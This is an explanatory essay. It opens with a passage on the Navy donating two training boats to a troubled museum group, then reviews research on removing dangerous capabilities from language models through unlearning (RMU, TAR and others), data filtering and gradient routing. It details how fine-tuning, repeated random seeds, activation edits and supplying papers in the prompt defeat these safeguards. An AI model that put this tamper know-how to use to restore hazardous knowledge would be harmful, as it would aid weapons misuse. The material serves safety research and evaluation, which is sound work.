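A more recent gift went much worse. In August 2024 the Navy gave two yard patrol craft, small vessels that had served at the Naval Academy, to the Louisville Naval Museum, a nonprofit. Nine months earlier, Maryland's attorney general had ordered the group to stop soliciting donations in the state. The group later abandoned both boats in Virginia and left others to deal with them, according to Annapolis Creative's *Navy donated two Naval Academy YP boats to Louisville Naval Museum* (2026). That account comes from one reporter's own website, but other outlets had already documented the group's troubles.

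The group formed in 2019 and had no physical museum, according to Chesapeake Bay Magazine's *WWII Crash Rescue Boat Seized by Federal Marshals*, which covered the seizure of another of its boats in Baltimore. Owensboro Times' *Abandoned ship* (2025) reports that a volunteer injured aboard a museum submarine won a $468,584 judgment against the group in 2022. Both the seizure and the judgment came before the Navy's gift, and a basic background check would have found them. The Navy did not answer Annapolis Creative's questions about whether it had run one.

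This should not count as a failure of the ship donation program, because the Navy seems to have disposed of the two craft as small boats. Both had earlier been for sale on the federal government's auction site, which is the normal route for service craft, the tugs, barges and other small vessels that support the fleet. NAVSEA's *Service Craft Disposal* describes public sale, or transfer to a federal or state agency, and does not mention gifts to private groups. A separate section of the U.S. Code, *Service craft stricken from Naval Vessel Register; obsolete boats*, covers selling or exchanging them.

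It is harder to settle whether the donation rules should have applied. Section 8676 covers "any vessel" struck from the register, whatever its size. The Navy struck a sister craft from the register in 2011, according to NavSource's *YP-696*, so the two given away in 2024 may well have been on the register too. The donation program has also taken small vessels before, including a harbor tug, *Hoga*, and a patrol boat, PTF-17, both listed in NAVSEA's *Navy Ship Donations* (2012). If the two craft were on the register, the statute's wording would seem to cover giving them to a nonprofit museum, but it is unclear which legal authority the Navy used.

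The Navy does not appear to have done its usual screening. An applicant with no museum and no pier should have failed the first phase, which requires a named berth and evidence from the berth's owner. Recipients of donated ships also pay for the tow, but Annapolis Creative reports that the Navy delivered these boats to Virginia at public expense. The case is therefore evidence of what can happen when the Navy gives vessels away without screening, and it makes the screening look more valuable.

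The same group also owned a third former Navy training craft, YP-675, which is easy to confuse with the other two. The group acquired it from a private owner, Victor Scoggin, in 2024. It soon partly sank in the Ohio River, and an Indiana state agency had to pump out the pollutants. Scoggin told the Owensboro Times that he had checked the group's paperwork and found nothing wrong.

Scoggin had bought YP-675 in 2011, after a university had used it for research, and described it as seaworthy when he gave it away. The group's crew then took it down the river. Former Navy vessels can evidently keep operating in private hands if they leave the service other than by museum donation. The ban on sailing comes with the museum contract, so a buyer who never signs one may be free to sail the ship.

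## Can a dangerous capability be removed from a finished model?

Published experiments suggest that a dangerous capability can't be reliably removed from a finished model. Researchers can use unlearning to make a model fail tests of dangerous knowledge while it keeps most of its other abilities, but a small amount of fine-tuning usually brings most of the knowledge back. The leading explanation is that unlearning mostly blocks a model's access to knowledge that remains in its weights. If so, unlearning is more like locking a ship's propeller shaft than removing its engines.

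Most of the evidence dates from 2024 and early 2025 and comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion weights, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion. The exact figures may not hold for models of that size, but papers from 2026 still report similar weaknesses.

### Testing for dangerous knowledge

Researchers who want to know whether a model has lost dangerous knowledge need a test that doesn't teach anyone to build a weapon. The standard one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). It has roughly 3,700 to 4,200 multiple-choice questions, depending on the version, about biology, chemistry and computer security. Specialists wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000, and at least two experts from different organizations checked each one.

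The questions cover knowledge that is related to dangerous knowledge but not especially dangerous itself, such as a laboratory technique that someone would have to learn before modifying a virus. The team removed questions that experts considered too sensitive and used 122 of the removed biology questions as a private test. Two models scored about as well on the private questions as on the public ones, both before and after unlearning, so the public questions seem to be a fair substitute for the sensitive ones, at least in biology.

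Each question has four options, so guessing scores about 25 percent. A low score suggests that the model lacks the knowledge, but a high score doesn't show that it could help someone build a weapon, which would also take planning and reasoning. The test is an especially weak measure of hacking ability, because picking the right answer to a question about security tools is much easier than breaking into one of AISI's simulated company networks.

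### How RMU works

Li's team also developed an unlearning method that became known as Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). Researchers still build on it, for instance in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). RMU fine-tunes the model to scramble its internal signals whenever the text touches on a dangerous subject, rather than to give particular answers.

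A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a list of several thousand numbers. It passes these lists through a series of layers, typically a few dozen, and each layer revises the numbers based on the surrounding words. Partway through, the list for "virus" might already reflect whether the text is about influenza or computers. After the last layer, the model uses the lists to predict the next word.

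To apply RMU, a developer needs two collections of text and an unchanged copy of the original model for comparison. One collection, the forget set, covers the dangerous subject. Li and colleagues used biology papers and hacking-related documents from GitHub, a site where programmers share software. The other, the retain set, is ordinary text that the model should handle as before. Li and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia.

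Training then adjusts the weights to reduce a quantity called the loss, which has one part for forgetting and one for retaining. In slightly simplified notation, Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, give it as:

Loss = F + α × R

F = the average of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² over the tokens t in the forget set

R = the average of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² over the tokens t in the retain set

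Here h(t) is the list of numbers that the model in training produces for token t at one chosen layer, and h₀(t) is the list that the frozen copy produces for the same token. The symbol u is a random list of numbers, scaled to have a length of 1 and fixed before training starts. The target is u multiplied by the number c, so a larger c puts the target farther from zero. The double bars and the small 2 stand for squared distance, which is the differences between matching numbers in the two lists, squared and added up. The number α is the weight the developer puts on preserving ordinary abilities.

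Suppose each list had two numbers, u was (0.6, 0.8) and c was 20. The target would be (12, 16). If the model produced (2, 1) for a token in a text about bioweapons, that token would contribute 10² + 15², or 325, to F. If the frozen copy produced (2, 1) for a harmless token and the model in training produced (2, 3), that token would contribute 4 to R. Reducing F moves the signals for dangerous text toward a meaningless target, while reducing R keeps the signals for other text close to the frozen copy's.

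Training changes only a few of the model's layers, which saves memory. Li and colleagues found that three neighboring layers were enough.

According to Łucki and colleagues, once a dangerous concept appears in a prompt, the scrambling distorts the model's signals for everything that follows, and the model produces gibberish. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, showed mathematically that RMU makes the model less confident about each next word, which leads to wrong or nonsensical answers. This is what one would expect if RMU disrupts the output without removing the knowledge, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge is still there.

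RMU works well as long as nobody changes the weights. Łucki and colleagues tested a version of Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. RMU cut its score on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4 to 29.9 percent, close to guessing. Its score on MMLU, a general test covering 57 subjects, fell only from 58.1 to 57.1 percent.

Unlearning can damage harmless knowledge close to its target without much change in the model's general score. One version of the WMDP paper describes a close relative of RMU called CUT, which calculates its direction by comparing the model's signals for a prompt about a novice with those for a prompt about an expert. CUT left college biology largely intact but removed much of the model's knowledge of introductory virology and computer security. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) reports a similar weakness in RMU, which pushes on all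 of a model's signals regardless of what they represent, even though harmful and harmless knowledge share many of them. This matters for hacking, because defenders need much the same knowledge as attackers. Li and colleagues suggest that a company could give everyone the unlearned model and keep the full version for approved security professionals. A developer that publishes only the unlearned weights could do this too, but only if users can't restore the removed knowledge.

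Li and colleagues designed their method for closed models, whose users can send prompts but can't change the weights. In a small trial with one biology question and one hacking question, an automated search failed to find a prompt that would extract the answer in 2,500 steps, though it had needed fewer than 50 on the original model. Publishing the weights lets users change them, which is a much harsher test than Li and colleagues intended.

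### Does the information leave the weights?

A model that fails a test may have lost the knowledge, or it may still have the knowledge and be unable to use it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, gave an exact definition of losing it. Their example is the founding year of the World Health Organization, 1948, which nobody could distinguish from 1949 by general reasoning. Let Y be the correct answer, θ the weights after the original training, and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. The unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if:

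I(U(θ), Y) = 0

The letter I stands for mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. In other words, if the true year had been 1949, the unlearned weights would be the same, apart from random variation. No method could then recover any information about the year from the weights.

Nobody can calculate this quantity directly for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger devised an indirect test. They took sets of largely unrelated facts, such as the dates of events in the 20th century, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of the facts, or 628 questions, and tested it on the other 157. Because learning the date of one event doesn't reveal the date of another, a model that starts getting the remaining dates right must still have had them after unlearning.

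The experiments tested three unlearning methods on Llama 3, an 8-billion-weight model from Meta. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, reverses ordinary training on the forget set, so the model gets worse at predicting that text. The third trains the model on wrong answers. Besides the dates, the experiments used general-knowledge questions and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions.

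In every case where the model had learned the facts in its original training, the unlearned version recovered at least 88 percent of the accuracy that the original reached after the same fine-tuning. This overstates the recovery a little, because guessing alone earns 25 percent. For example, if the original scored 60 percent, the unlearned version would score about 53, which is about four-fifths of the original's improvement over guessing.

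Stronger unlearning didn't help much. Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU, an unlearning method, until accuracy on the material the model was supposed to keep had dropped to 25 percent, but the dates were still recoverable.

Łucki and colleagues got a similar result with far less data. They fine-tuned the RMU version of Zephyr-7B on ten harmless biology texts, and its score on the dangerous biology questions rose from 29.9 to 61.6 percent, just short of the 64.4 percent the model scored before RMU. Those texts could hardly have contained the answers to the 1,273 questions.

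They also gave the same treatment to a copy of the model that had received only refusal training on the same subjects. Its score rose from 27.9 to 57.0 percent, so RMU was at least as easy to undo as the refusal training it was meant to improve on. Negative preference optimization, a gentler method related to reversed training, did somewhat better, at 52.7 percent, but it had already lowered the model's general knowledge score by six points. With 1,000 harmless samples, the dangerous knowledge came back in full whichever method they had used.

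### Why the knowledge comes back

The leading explanation is that unlearning teaches a model to suppress certain knowledge, and fine-tuning teaches it to stop suppressing it. RMU changes a few layers so that they disrupt the model's internal processing when a dangerous subject comes up. The other layers still hold what they learned from trillions of words of text. An attacker only has to get the changed layers behaving normally again, not reteach the model thousands of facts, and fine-tuning on almost any ordinary text can do that.

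Łucki and colleagues raised the RMU model's score to 64.7 percent without any training, by altering its internal signals while it ran. Its weights never changed, so the model can't have relearned anything. They also traced much of RMU's effect to less than 1 percent of the weights.

Deeb and Roger tested whether the fine-tuning gave away the answers, or whether large models simply learn fast, by using made-up people with random birth years that no model could have seen before. Training on four-fifths of these birth years didn't teach the rest to a model that had never been trained on any of them. Its accuracy on the rest was at most 31.2 percent, only slightly better than guessing.

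The same birthdays provide the best evidence against the suppression account. Deeb and Roger first taught them to a model by fine-tuning, then applied unlearning, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them as before. RMU failed again. But with either gradient difference or training on wrong answers, the model regained less than 35 percent of its accuracy on the remaining birthdays. That is probably not much better than guessing, as we would expect if the birthdays had really been removed.

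This may only work for facts that a model has learned recently. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes fairly superficial changes that are easy to reverse, and they tried only one set of facts taught this way. A model usually gets its dangerous knowledge from its original training, where the same material may appear in many texts. Some researchers test unlearning on newly taught facts because it is convenient, but these tests could make unlearning look more effective than it is.

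Even if retraining failed to bring back a model's original knowledge, that wouldn't prove the knowledge was gone. A method could hide each fact in a different part of the network, so that recovering some facts would leave the rest hidden. Deeb and Roger built a model that concealed particular birthdays while still giving others, and retraining raised its accuracy on the hidden ones from 35 to 83 percent. Their test can therefore detect at least one fairly fine-grained kind of hiding, though an artificial one.

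More importantly, the test works only for separate facts. Hacking is largely a skill, like programming, and practicing one part of a skill improves the others, so nobody could tell whether a model had remembered the other parts or relearned them. The WMDP hacking questions don't help much either, because the small models in these studies answered fewer than half of them correctly to begin with, leaving little to remove. Łucki and colleagues concentrated on biology for this reason. The case for suppression is therefore strong for biological facts but only suggestive for hacking.

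### Training against a simulated attacker

If fine-tuning undoes unlearning, a developer can try to train the model in advance to resist it. A safeguard's tamper resistance is how well it survives deliberate changes to the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method called Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which simulates fine-tuning attacks many times during training.

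The developer first applies ordinary unlearning, then runs two loops, one inside the other. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker takes a copy of the weights and fine-tunes it for 64 steps, each a small correction of the weights, to recover the dangerous knowledge. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy handles dangerous text, then adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would have achieved less. A new attack begins from the adjusted weights, and the cycle repeats 750 times.

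In simplified notation, the outer loop looks for the weights θ that make this sum as small as possible:

λ₁ × (the average of T(A(θ)) over simulated attacks A) + λ₂ × R(θ)

A(θ) denotes the weights after attack A. T is low when the attacked model's next-word predictions on dangerous text are highly uncertain. As in RMU, R keeps the model's behavior on harmless text close to what it was. The two λs set the balance between T and R, which for biology was 4 to 1 in favor of resisting attacks.

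An exact solution would require calculating how each change to the starting weights affects the result of 64 further steps, which may not be feasible for a large model. As a shortcut, Tamirisa and colleagues treat the attack as a fixed shift added to the weights. Choosing T to reward uncertainty blocked the simulated attacks from start to finish. When T instead rewarded making the attacker's errors as large as possible, the model learned to produce huge errors in the attacker's first few steps, after which the attack succeeded.

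The results for TAR looked very good. Tamirisa and colleagues ran up to 26 kinds of fine-tuning attack, most of them 500 steps long, on an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model. The undefended model scored 70.5 percent on the dangerous biology questions. After the attacks, the model scored 35.2 percent on average with TAR and 64.9 percent with RMU. On the hacking questions, it scored 28.6 percent with TAR and 42.2 percent with RMU after the attacks.

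TAR also lowered accuracy on general knowledge by an average of 10.6 percentage points, a large loss for a developer to accept. A few attacks still succeeded, mainly ones that train a small set of additional weights instead of changing the existing ones.

### Small changes in the test

TAR did much worse when another team tested it. In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) repeated three of the original attacks on the published TAR model, using the original code. They ran each attack five times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training examples. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and the third got the model to about 45 percent. In the new runs, the best of five tries passed 60 percent for each attack.

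The original figures fell within the range of the new results, so they were not wrong. But an attacker can try many times and keep the best result, so for a safeguard against deliberate misuse, the worst case matters much more than the average. If an attack works one time in five, ten independent tries have about an 89 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

Qi and colleagues found the same problem with RepNoise, a defense that pushes a model's signals for harmful questions toward random noise at every layer. Its developers had tested it with the training examples in one fixed order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the examples, some runs left the defended model almost as likely to answer harmful questions as an undefended one. Switching to more common training software or modestly changing the attack's settings made the attacks on both defenses more reliable.

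TAR seems to have worked partly by making the attacker's training unstable in its first few steps, a problem much like the one Tamirisa and colleagues had tried to avoid when designing it. If an attack fails because its training became unstable, that is little evidence that the knowledge is gone.

Even the wording of the test affected the scores. The first published version of the TAR model scored about 25 percent on the dangerous biology questions in the standard format. It scored over 45 percent, without any tampering, when Qi and colleagues put the same questions in an ordinary chat format and read the full answers. The developers later released a new version that corrected an error in their training data, and it no longer had this weakness.

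The corrected version often responded with nonsense to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" It scored 4.8 percent on a test of grade-school math problems, compared with 74.4 percent for the original model. It also complied more often with other kinds of harmful request, probably because the new training had undone some of its earlier training to refuse them. On one test, the share of harmful requests it answered rose from 4.3 to 18.8 percent.

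In the version of their paper that Qi and colleagues examined, Tamirisa and colleagues claimed resistance to as many as 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. In a later version, which cites the criticism, they claim resistance to only hundreds of steps.

### Tampering as a routine test

Che, Casper and colleagues made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025). They applied eight unlearning methods to the same 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model to produce 65 models, then tried 11 attacks on each. Five attacks used only prompts, and six altered the weights or the internal signals. The team included people who had helped develop at least three of the methods, so it had no obvious reason to want them to fail.

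None of the methods withstood every attack. The table gives some of Che and colleagues' results for the best version of each method. ELM and RR are newer methods that, like RMU, were among the better ones at removing knowledge without making the model less useful.

| Model | Dangerous biology score | Score after the strongest tampering | Conversation quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 71% | 7.8 |
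| RMU | 26% | 57% | 6.8 |
| ELM | 24% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RR | 26% | 66% | 7.6 |
| TAR | 28% | 36% | 1.2 |

ELM and RR appeared to remove nearly all of the dangerous capability, but the attacks restored almost all of it. TAR withstood the attacks, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation, so its resistance had little practical value.

The fine-tuning attacks in this study were small, with at most 16 steps and 128 examples. For six of the eight methods, a single step raised the score by more than 25 points. TAR did well here but badly in the study by Qi and colleagues, whose attacks ran for 1,000 steps. The two results are compatible because TAR can resist a brief attack but not a longer one that someone repeats a few times. RMU's score reached 57 percent, 13 points below the original. RMU may have destroyed some knowledge, or 16 steps may not have been enough to restore it all.

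Che and colleagues also propose tampering as a way to test models that nobody outside the company can alter. No tester can try every prompt, so a model that passes today may fail when someone thinks of a better prompt. On 64 of the 65 models, fine-tuning extracted at least as much knowledge as the best of the five prompt-based attacks. It matched or beat a private attack from AISI on 60 of them. A developer who measures the knowledge that fine-tuning restores therefore gets a fairly cautious estimate of what prompts might extract later.

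Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can tamper with it, but the developer can run the same attacks before release. Such testing would serve roughly the same purpose as the signed and verified certificate for demilitarized equipment. It was apparently not common practice in mid-2025. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found no sign in companies' public statements that the leading open-weight developers were rigorously testing their models with the safeguards removed, though some may have done so privately or started since.

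More recent papers suggest that defending against fine-tuning alone is not enough. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* points out that people who run a model on their own machines can manipulate its prompts or internal signals with far fewer resources than retraining requires. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) comes to a similar conclusion. This makes sense if the knowledge is still in the weights, since an attacker then doesn't need to put it back.

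Researchers have made some progress on making defenses consistent. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares RepNoise with a newer method, BECON, using three random seeds for each. After one attack, the harmfulness scores (lower is better) were 16, 44 and 37 for RepNoise and 27, 25 and 25 for BECON. After another attack, BECON's scores were again much steadier but no better on average. A developer can better predict how well BECON will work, but it is still only a partial safeguard because it lets some harm through.

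### What partial resistance is worth

Defenders of this research reply that a safeguard doesn't have to be unbreakable to be useful. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that an attacker won't use a large fraction of the computing power it took to train the model, since anyone with that much could train a model with no safeguards. On this view, tamper resistance only has to make an attack take enough computing power that most people give up or look elsewhere. Deeb and Roger also accept that safety may not require complete removal if the knowledge is hard enough to reach.

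Qi and colleagues would like AI developers to be as specific about which attacks a safeguard can resist as security ratings are for safes. A safe with a TL-15 rating should withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, so a bank can make sure a guard arrives in time. The comparison is useful, but a rating in minutes works for safes because someone will interrupt the burglar. Nobody interrupts a person fine-tuning a downloaded model at home, so only the total effort counts, and an attacker can spread that effort over months.

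So far the attacker's effort looks small. A defense that fails after five tries multiplies the attacker's computing bill by about five, which is no great obstacle when each try is cheap. The attacker also needs some skill, but AI models can increasingly supply that. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, argues that once a model can help with the engineering, tamper resistance is largely a matter of raising costs. It calls the present barriers "frighteningly low" but improving. Much of the improvement it describes comes from keeping dangerous material out of the training data, which the next section covers.

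Partial resistance is more useful against accidents than against deliberate attacks. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards even when nobody intends it, so a law firm that trains a model on its own letters might make it less safe without noticing. The firm won't try five random seeds or look for settings that defeat the defense. A safeguard that survives ordinary fine-tuning would therefore protect the firm and its clients, provided the model can still write the firm's letters.

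## Does it work better to keep the capability from being learned?

Keeping a model from learning a capability works better than removing it afterward for some kinds of knowledge, such as the biology of dangerous viruses. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, which is like building a ship without an engine. Fine-tuning then has no knowledge to uncover, so an attacker has to teach the model the subject. In the most thorough public experiment, models built this way withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. The evidence that this works for hacking is much weaker, because a model may learn most of what it needs from ordinary programming material.

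The simplest method is data filtering, which removes chosen material from the training data so that the model does not learn it. The drawback is that a developer has to choose what to filter before it pays for months of training, just as a shipyard has to leave out the engine before it closes up the hull. Moonshot, for example, saw Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability rise when training was already under way.

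### How a filter works

Training data can run to hundreds of millions of documents, so nobody can read it all. A practical filter clears most documents with a test that takes very little compute and examines the rest more carefully. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pipeline in unusual detail. The team, from the research group EleutherAI, AISI and the University of Oxford, wanted to keep out the kind of biology that the WMDP test covers.

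The test that takes little compute is a blocklist. A language model read about 15,000 scientific papers on the target subject and picked out technical terms that rarely appear in ordinary text. In a second pass, it kept only the terms relevant to biological risk. The team also dropped terms common in harmless biology papers, which left 6,178. The filter kept any document with fewer than two of these terms, and about 92 percent of the web pages passed.

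The remaining documents went to a classifier, a small model that sorts text into categories. The team had trained it on about 198,000 labeled examples, including papers that an AI model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognize more than scientific prose. It scored each chunk of a document from 0 to 1, and the pipeline removed the whole document if any chunk scored above the low threshold of 0.0105.

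Filtering everything this way took about a day and a half on 80 specialized chips. Building the classifier and running the filter together added 0.83 percent to the computing needed to train the model.

The larger drawback is that filtering also removes harmless text. On a test set, the blocklist caught 98 percent of the documents it was meant to, but only 44 percent of the documents it flagged belonged to the target subject. Its terms include "coronaviruses," "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine," so an ordinary article about public health could easily contain two of them.

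Harmless documents probably made up an even larger share of what was removed from the open web, where few pages have anything to do with biological weapons. The blocklist alone removed 8.4 percent of web documents. When the team added the classifier and raised its threshold to 0.5, the pipeline removed only 0.9 percent. The classifier therefore rated about eight in nine blocklisted documents as more likely harmless than dangerous.

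### What the filtered models could still do

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They trained each one on about 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of a mixture with more science and worked questions. The models had the same design and the same amount of training text, so differences between them should come mainly from the filters. The computing contract for all these runs cost $476,000, which helps explain why few academic groups do this kind of work.

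The team also found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent on the standard WMDP biology questions. Three other AI models correctly answered 405 of the 1,273 questions without seeing the question. A score well above 25 percent can therefore reflect test-taking tricks as well as knowledge. The team dropped those 405 questions and also made a harder version of the test, which hides the four options from the model and checks which one it rates most likely.

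| Training data | Shortcut questions dropped | Options hidden | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Blocklist throughout | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added for the final 50 billion tokens | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answer options were hidden. They scored about ten points above guessing when the options were visible, so either some knowledge got past the filters or some shortcuts remained in the questions. Filtering hardly reduced general ability. The model filtered with the classifier averaged 57.9 percent on four general tests, slightly above the unfiltered model's 56.1 percent.

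O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on the target papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips. The filtered models were still substantially resistant at the end, whereas earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

Fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text, perhaps the more telling test, did not improve the filtered models' scores on the dangerous questions. The same fine-tuning quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that, like RMU, disrupts a finished model's internal signals when a dangerous subject comes up. Training on harmless text can stop a model from suppressing facts it has learned, but can't supply missing ones.

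The headline result calls for caution for two reasons. First, the team reports the average of four attacks, while a determined attacker would keep the best one, as Qi and colleagues showed with earlier defenses. Second, as O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge, 10,000 steps is not much fine-tuning in absolute terms. Anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands. The researchers expect good training material to be harder to find than computing power.

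### A ship without an engine can still be under tow

A filtered model hasn't learned the dangerous facts, but it can still read and use them when somebody else supplies them. O'Brien and colleagues had an AI model write 1,000 biology questions from the summaries of scientific papers. When the prompt included the relevant summary, the filtered models answered well, much like the unfiltered one.

Circuit breaking helped here because it also disrupts a model that is reading about the subject. The two methods together resisted more kinds of attack than either did alone. But every defense, including the combination, failed when the team fine-tuned the models and also put the summary in the prompt.

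This matters more now that models can search the web. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of AI safety methods, warns that a model trained without a dangerous capability may still acquire it through search tools. O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person with the same tools could find the information without the model's help. That is a good answer for a single fact, but it is less convincing when a model can read hundreds of papers, combine them and explain the result to a beginner.

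Besides filtering the training data, the team tried teaching the models false biology. They had an AI model rewrite the target papers with errors, some subtle and some glaring, and mixed the rewritten papers into the last part of training. This gave no clear benefit over filtering and often raised the models' scores on the dangerous questions. The team suspects that even false papers made the models more familiar with the subject and helped them guess.

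### How much a filter can afford to miss

Anthropic ran its own filtering experiments at about the same time, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of spotting harmful text. Asking Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a large model, to judge each document was the most accurate, but it would have cost too much for the whole training set. The team therefore used a much smaller model that was nearly as accurate.

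Adding the large model as a second check on the small one's decisions made the filter worse, probably because the team had measured accuracy on AI-written documents, which differ from those on the real web. A classifier that does well on such a test can still miss much of what it is meant to catch.

The filter lowered the trained model's score on harmful questions from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, with no significant loss on harmless tests. Anthropic calls this a 33 percent reduction because it counts only the points above the 25 percent expected from guessing. By the same measure, the strictest filter in *Deep Ignorance* achieved a 42 percent reduction when the model was shown the answer options and a complete reduction when it was not. However, Anthropic's model had little knowledge of the subject to begin with, so its result is weak evidence about more capable models. Chen and colleagues did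 not test whether fine-tuning could restore the knowledge.

Dangerous material often appears in otherwise harmless documents, and a filter that works on whole documents has to keep or discard each one entirely. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights. In a news report on the war in Syria, their filter could hide the lines about a skin disease and leave the rest.

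They measured success by how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. For the largest model, this was about one-thirtieth of the full training run with document filtering, and less than one seven-thousandth with token filtering. The token-filtered model scored close to guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. It lost a little ability in biology, which is closely related to medicine, and none in less related subjects.

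Document filtering resisted fine-tuning much less here than in *Deep Ignorance*. To recover fully, the document-filtered model needed only 1.5 times as much medical text as a model treated with RMU, while the model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much as the RMU model. Medicine comes up all over the web, so a document filter probably misses many useful passages. The advantage of filtering over unlearning seems to depend heavily on how thorough the filter is.

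Even a small amount of text that gets past the filter can matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, learned some basic French from phrases quoted in a few of its English training documents. In their own experiments, a slightly higher error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more text, including more harmless text, but the model then gets worse at everything unless the developer also trains it for longer.

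### What happens in larger models

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, larger filtered models fell further behind unfiltered models of the same size on the filtered-out subject, which is encouraging. But a large filtered model may still know more about the subject than a small unfiltered one.

Even if filtering holds a model back by a large factor, the model can still learn a lot about the filtered subject. As a rough example, suppose a developer trained a model with 10²⁶ operations, about 3,000 times as many as each model in *Deep Ignorance* needed. If document filtering held it back thirtyfold, it would know as much about the subject as an unfiltered model trained with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, still 100 times as many as the unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* needed. If token filtering held it back 7,000-fold, it would know as much as an unfiltered model trained with about half as many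 operations as the one in *Deep Ignorance*. The real factors could be larger, since both grew with model size.

Large models also learn more from each example. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering might stop becoming more effective at some model size, because a very capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that slip through, or from a handful supplied in a prompt. It might also infer the withheld material from the remaining data. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that a filter has correctly approved as harmless. A filter that uses a list of English terms would also miss most dangerous text in other languages. The web text in *Deep Ignorance* was English, but a leading model reads dozens of languages.

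### Building a removable engine

AI models usually lack key points like the ones the Defense Department destroys in military equipment. Some researchers are trying to create them by confining what a model learns about a dangerous subject to one part of the network, which they delete before release.

Training adjusts each of a model's weights according to a quantity called the gradient. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) block or weaken some of these adjustments depending on the training text. In one experiment, they trained a small model on children's stories and tried to remove what it learned from stories that mentioned forests or trees. They added units to several layers and steered most of the learning from those stories into these units. Then they deleted the added units and briefly trained the model on other stories to repair the damage.

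Like filtering, this method requires the developer to identify dangerous text, but it can also handle some of the text the developer misses. When Cloud and colleagues steered a model's learning about the word "California" into one part of the network, words such as "Oregon," "Texas" and "Sacramento" also became linked to that part, though nobody had steered them there. Once part of a network specializes in a subject, it tends to learn related material too. When only some of the forest stories were labeled, the method removed the subject better than filtering did.

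Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, refined this into selective gradient masking. The method divides every layer into a large general part and a small removable part, then handles text differently depending on its label.

| Text | Parts the model uses | Parts that learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled dangerous | Both | Removable part |
| Labeled harmless | General part | General part |
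| Unlabeled | Both | Both |

After training, the developer sets every weight in the removable part to zero. The model can still work without that part because it was trained that way on harmless text.

To see how much knowledge leaks into the general part, the team trained models on stories in English and Spanish and then removed their knowledge of Spanish. In one run, a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, had no label. After the removal, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 1 million tokens of it. A filter that missed the same text would have let the model learn from all 144 million. Leakage was also lower in larger models, although the largest had only 64 million weights.

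Shilov and colleagues then removed biology knowledge from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. Restoring it took 92 million tokens of biology text, about two-thirds of the roughly 137 million in the original training data. Restoring it after RMU took only 13 million. The strictest filter did as well as their method, but it also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. Their method needed 5 to 6 percent more computing to reach the same general ability.

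In the largest test so far, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues gave one model four removable modules, for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a specialized kind of programming (*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, July 2026). Deleting a module worked nearly as well as filtering its subject out of the training data, and the resulting model resisted malicious fine-tuning about as well as a filtered one. These results held for models with between 50 million and 5 billion weights. Developers could set up the model in 16 ways after one training run, whereas filtering would need a separate run for each.

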